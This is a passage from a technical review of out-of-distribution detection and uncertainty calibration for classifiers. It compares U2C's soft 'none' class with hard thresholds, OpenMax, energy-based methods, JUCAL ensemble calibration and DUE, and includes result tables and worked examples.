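| NINCO | 40.3 (−3.3) | 35.4 (−2.4) | 18.6 (−1.5) | 35.1 (−4.1) |
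| SSB-Hard | 51.8 (−2.4) | 50.3 (−1.6) | 33.1 (−0.9) | 49.9 (−1.7) |
| iNaturalist | 22.6 (−5.3) | 8.9 (−1.3) | 7.3 (−2.0) | 19.6 (−5.0) |
| Texture | 29.8 (−4.1) | 11.1 (−0.7) | 14.6 (−2.7) | 6.0 (−1.2) |
| OpenImage-O | 28.6 (−5.0) | 17.5 (−2.4) | 11.1 (−2.0) | 21.9 (−4.4) |

The ECE falls in all 20 combinations of score and OOD set. With the maximum logit on iNaturalist, it falls by about a quarter, while false acceptances fall by only 7%, so most of the improvement comes from lower confidence in the OOD inputs that are still accepted.

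The improvements in error with the maximum logit are weak evidence for the soft rule. In this case, U2C compares the largest class logit with a function of that same logit. As long as $h$ rises with $u$, this gives the same decisions as a hard threshold on the maximum logit with a different $\theta$. The results are consistent with a stricter threshold, since U2C makes slightly more errors on all five sets of known classes and fewer on all five sets of outsiders.

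The kNN results are better evidence. U2C lowers the error on the unused half of ImageNet by 0.3 points and lowers false acceptances on every OOD set, by 4.3 points on average. A stricter distance threshold could not do both, because every rejected ID photograph counts as an error. The logits therefore add information here that the distance lacks.

The choice of score still matters more than the choice between a hard and a soft rule. Averaged over the five OOD sets, the hard rule accepts 65% of OOD inputs when the score is the maximum logit and 44% when it is ASH, at nearly the same ID error. Switching to U2C while keeping the maximum logit lowers the acceptance rate from 65% to 62%.

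Under covariate shift, U2C tends to do slightly worse. Its error is higher in 9 of the 12 combinations, and with kNN on ImageNet-R the error rises by 0.7 points and the ECE by 2.9. A drawing of a known animal probably lies far from the stored photographs and also has weak logits, and both raise the probability of the extra class when the drawing belongs in a known one. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz give no error bars, explaining that they fixed the split once and nothing else was random. Sampling error remains even with a fixed split, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little.

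The Mahalanobis column needs careful reading because error jumps nine points between the two halves of the data, and ECE jumps from 7.7% to 21.4%. If the network is about as accurate on the photographs it keeps in both halves, the rule must be rejecting about 17% of the second half instead of 5%. Such a strict threshold also makes the results on outsiders look better. If scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the share of NINCO accepted would rise from 30.8% to about 57% at a true rejection rate of 5%.

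The error also jumps with a larger ResNet-152, from 23.0% to 30.7%, and rises less with a vision transformer, from 19.8% to 22.1%. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz don't explain why. U2C reduces the error by only half a point, as expected, since it learns $h$ from the same half that produced the misleading threshold.

With the vision transformer, ASH barely separates OOD images from ID images. The hard rule accepts between 91% and 94% of every OOD set, while a random score would accept 95%. It therefore rejects about 5% of ID images while catching few more OOD images than chance would. U2C lowers the ID error from 22.9% to 19.1%, presumably by accepting most of those ID images again. It also accepts fewer textures, but more of SSB-Hard.

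### Straight lines and curves

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also tried a linear $h$ and got mixed results, although they present these as showing the importance of a nonlinear function.

| Measure | Hard rule | Nonlinear U2C | Linear U2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, Texture, ASH | 16.3 | 16.6 | 51.8 |
| Error, iNaturalist, ASH | 15.9 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Error, Texture, kNN | 10.5 | 9.3 | 26.7 |
| Error, iNaturalist, kNN | 58.5 | 51.1 | 34.9 |
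| ECE, unused half of ImageNet, maximum logit | 6.2 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| ECE, ImageNet-C, maximum logit | 48.0 | 47.6 | 21.8 |

The linear version fails badly with ASH on the far-OOD sets. It accepts about half the textures, while the hard rule accepts only a sixth. But it has a lower ECE than the nonlinear version on every set of known classes, with all four scores. On corrupted photographs, its ECE is lower because the network is overconfident and moving any probability to "none" brings the confidence closer to the accuracy, not because it recognizes the photographs better.

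The paper reports no measured NLL for any version. The claim that U2C improves on the hard rule's NLL rests on the lemma behind the four infinite and finite cases, and on the fact that a softmax never outputs an exact zero. But even a system that ignores the epistemic score and always gives "none" a probability of 0.2 has a finite NLL, and its penalty for the tractor is 1.6, lower than the 2.5 in the example above.

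### What the extra probability means

The main objection to U2C is that its labels for the extra class are invented. The class contains unusual cows and camels, not outsiders, so nothing guarantees that its probability matches the share of outsiders among similar inputs.

The relabelling causes another problem, because the score alone then determines which held-out photographs have the label "none". The true conditional probabilities, which minimise the expected NLL, are therefore 0 and 1, and there is no uncertainty left for the fit to learn. Below $\theta$ the loss always falls as the extra logit falls, and above $\theta$ it falls as the extra logit rises. With no limit on its shape, the fitted function would go to minus infinity below $\theta$ and plus infinity above it, which reproduces the reject-or-classify rule.

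Even a straight line $h(u)=a(u-t)$, with $t$ just below $\theta$, approaches the hard rule as its slope $a$ grows. With $a=100$ and $t=7.2$, the blurred cow's probability of "none" rises from 0.00001 at a score of 7.1 to 0.9998 at 7.3.

The graded probabilities must therefore come from whatever keeps the function smooth, such as a restricted shape, a penalty on steep slopes or early stopping. The paper does not specify the form of the nonlinear function. Its results are consistent with this account, since the more flexible version's ECE is much closer to the hard rule's than the linear version's is. At its best fit, a line with a free slope and intercept would make practically the same decisions as the hard rule. The linear version accepts 35.5 points more textures, so either its fit ended far from the optimum or something restricted the line.

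With a share $\omega$ of outsiders and a likelihood ratio $g(x)$, the correct odds of "none" are $\omega g(x)/(1-\omega)$. U2C matches them only if

$$h(u(x))=\log\sum_{j=1}^{c}e^{z_j/T}+\log g(x)+\log\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

The first term cancels the effect of the logits' size. Strong logits should therefore lower the probability of "none" only to the extent that they provide evidence, beyond what $u$ captures, that the input is not an outsider. The second term is the likelihood ratio, which can't be estimated from ID data alone. The third depends on where the system is deployed. If the share of outsiders drops from 20% to 2%, the correct extra logit falls by 2.5 for every input.

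U2C replaces the last two terms with its own convention. If $h$ has a free intercept, the best fit makes the average probability of "none" on the held-out photographs exactly 5%, because the engineer relabelled 5% of them. If she had relabelled 10%, the average would be 10%, even with no change in the pasture.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz reasonably reply that their setting contains no OOD data. Someone who must output a probability without having seen an outsider needs some convention, and the theorem that ID data alone can't identify a nearly optimal rule applies to every competing method too. A probability of 0.08 for the tractor is a better default than zero. An engineer who later learns that outsiders are rarer than she assumed can also correct it by subtracting a constant from the extra logit, but this correction has no effect on an output of 0 or 1.

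The reply no longer holds once she has some labelled photographs from the pasture. She can then keep the form of U2C, fit the slope and intercept of $h$ on real outsiders and real animals, and estimate the probability that a photograph from the pasture shows an outsider. I expect a few hundred labels to matter more than the shape of the curve.

For systems in which abstaining does less harm than a wrong answer, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz raise the possibility of relabeling the network's confident mistakes on held-out data as "none" too. This might well improve decisions, but the extra class would then mean "better not to answer", and its probability would be an even poorer measure of whether an input is an outsider.

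A soft rule also can't recover information that its inputs lack. U2C uses only the logits and the score, so if a dog has the same representation as a cat, it gets the cat's output under either rule. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz acknowledge this limit and call such cases unknown unknowns.

### Other ways to build an extra class

OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, is an earlier way of adding an "unknown" logit to a trained network. For each class, it stores the average logit vector of the correctly classified training examples and fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest distances from that average, much as SPADE does with its nearest-neighbour distances. For a new input, it measures how extreme the distance to each of the top classes is and subtracts a corresponding share of that class's logit. The "unknown" logit is the sum of the subtracted amounts.

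Suppose a strange animal gets a logit of 4 for "cow" and 1 for the other class, and it is so far from the average cow that OpenMax moves 60% of the cow logit to "unknown". The logits become 1.6, 1 and 2.4, and the softmax gives (0.26, 0.15, 0.59). Unlike U2C, OpenMax measures strangeness relative to each class, so it allows larger distances in a more varied class. It still shares U2C's basic weakness, because its distribution describes only how far cows are from the average cow, and the probability that an input is an outsider depends on a convention for turning that distance into a logit.

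Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) train the extra output together with the classifier in their method, Energy-based Open-World Softmax, and report better calibration than existing methods. They prove that their training objective makes the extra output capture the distribution of the inputs. The extra output therefore targets the density $p(x)$ and is subject to the objection that a density is not a likelihood ratio.

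Li and colleagues add to that objection by pointing out that expressing the inputs in other units, such as the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness, changes their densities and can change their ranking by density. They add that the likelihood ratio stays the same because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor.

They also show that a better density model can be a worse detector. They modelled the ImageNet representations of a ResNet-50 as a mixture with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix. As they did so, the model fitted in-distribution images progressively worse, but its detection of out-of-distribution images steadily improved. Among generative models of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, a better fit to the faces did not consistently mean better detection of CIFAR-10 images.

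An alternative is to train the extra class on real outliers, which gives it true labels. The network can then learn features that separate outliers from the known classes, which adjusting a finished network cannot achieve. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since these resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

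The experiment has only two known classes and two kinds of outlier, so an extra class can easily fail in it, and a large, varied collection of outliers would cover more cases. Still, it shows that a trained extra class gives the probability that an input is an outlier like those in training, assuming such outliers are as common as they were in training. Li and colleagues consider a class for "anything else" the most natural way to repair a classifier, provided its examples represent the outliers it will later encounter. They think it is unrealistic to expect such representative examples for self-driving cars, where each surprise is new.

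*Socrates Loss* (2026) uses an unknown class in training for a different purpose, to improve the calibration of the classifier's confidence. The class doesn't have to stand for outsiders to do this.

### Calibrating on real labels

*JUCAL* adjusts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately and needs no invented labels. It starts from an ensemble of $M$ networks with logits $f_m(x)$ and mean logits $\bar f(x)$, and outputs

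$$\bar p(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2\,f_m(x)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature applied to every member. The constant $c_2$ increases the members' disagreement when it is above 1 and reduces it when it is below 1, without changing their mean. JUCAL picks the pair that gives the lowest NLL on the true labels of held-out examples.

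Suppose two networks classify a photograph of an ordinary cow, and the logit for "cow" exceeds that for "camel" by 2.2 in one and by 1.8 in the other. Their average probability of "cow" is 0.88. For a more unusual photograph, the differences are 4 and 0, and the average is 0.74. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$, the first average falls only to 0.87, while the second falls to 0.51. A single temperature could not do this, because one high enough to bring 0.74 near 0.5 would also remove the justified confidence in the ordinary cow.

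Stretching can also help where the members differ only in confidence. With logits $(x,-x)$ and $(2x,-2x)$ at $x=5$, both members give the same class a probability close to 1. Setting $c_2=4$ switches the first member's prediction to the other class and lowers the average probability of the original class to about 0.5. It is unclear whether the held-out data would ever lead to so large a constant.

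The paper tests JUCAL on predictions from fine-tuned language models such as BERT and T5, using six text classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. JUCAL lowered the NLL by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. It also shortened, by up to 20%, the list of labels needed to include the right one 99% of the time. On most of the 12 datasets, five networks with JUCAL did better than 50 networks with temperature scaling. Fitting JUCAL's two constants took a few minutes on a CPU, while training the models had taken 3,800 GPU hours.

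Part of the gain doesn't depend on $c_2$, because applying a temperature to each member before averaging, instead of afterwards, also improved the ranking of uncertain inputs and shortened the lists of labels. Tests on image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, used smaller convolutional networks. The calibration sets were all fairly large, which the paper lists as a limitation.

These results for probabilities are stronger than U2C's because the paper measures the NLL directly and uses real labels. But they concern only the known classes. JUCAL has no extra class, so the most uncertain prediction it can make for a screwdriver is half "cow" and half "camel". Its main evidence about inputs far from the data comes from artificial examples in one and two dimensions.

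Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, do calibrate a probability that something is wrong with the input. Their system, DUE, watches a model that infers people's intentions from images or video with accompanying text. It distinguishes two failures. The text may not belong to the picture, or it may belong and the model's answer may still be wrong. DUE computes a raw score for each failure and converts each into a probability with a separate monotone function, fitted on held-out cases for which the outcome is known. The second function uses matched pairs only, so it gives the chance of a wrong answer when the input is sound. The total is

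$$U_{\text{total}}=U_{\text{input}}+(1-U_{\text{input}})\,U_{\text{answer}}.$$

If the chance of a mismatch is 0.3 and the chance of a wrong answer when there is no mismatch is 0.2, then the chance of no mismatch and a correct answer is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The chance of a mismatch or a wrong answer is therefore 0.44.

The probabilities of an abstaining classifier factor in the same way. An engineer with labelled outsiders could fit a monotone function from $u$ to the probability of "none", then multiply the network's class probabilities by one minus that probability. The observed rates of 0.095 and 0.75, which replaced the hard rule's 0 and 1 earlier, form the crudest such function, with a single step at the threshold.

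Gao and colleagues report that DUE detects both kinds of failure better than the methods they compared it with. They created the mismatched inputs by pairing each picture with a similar but wrong text, so the first probability is calibrated for that kind of mismatch at the frequency they chose. They count a mismatched input as aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz would count an outsider as epistemic. Neither their paper nor the JUCAL paper includes a comparison with U2C, so the evidence for U2C still comes mainly from Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's own experiments.
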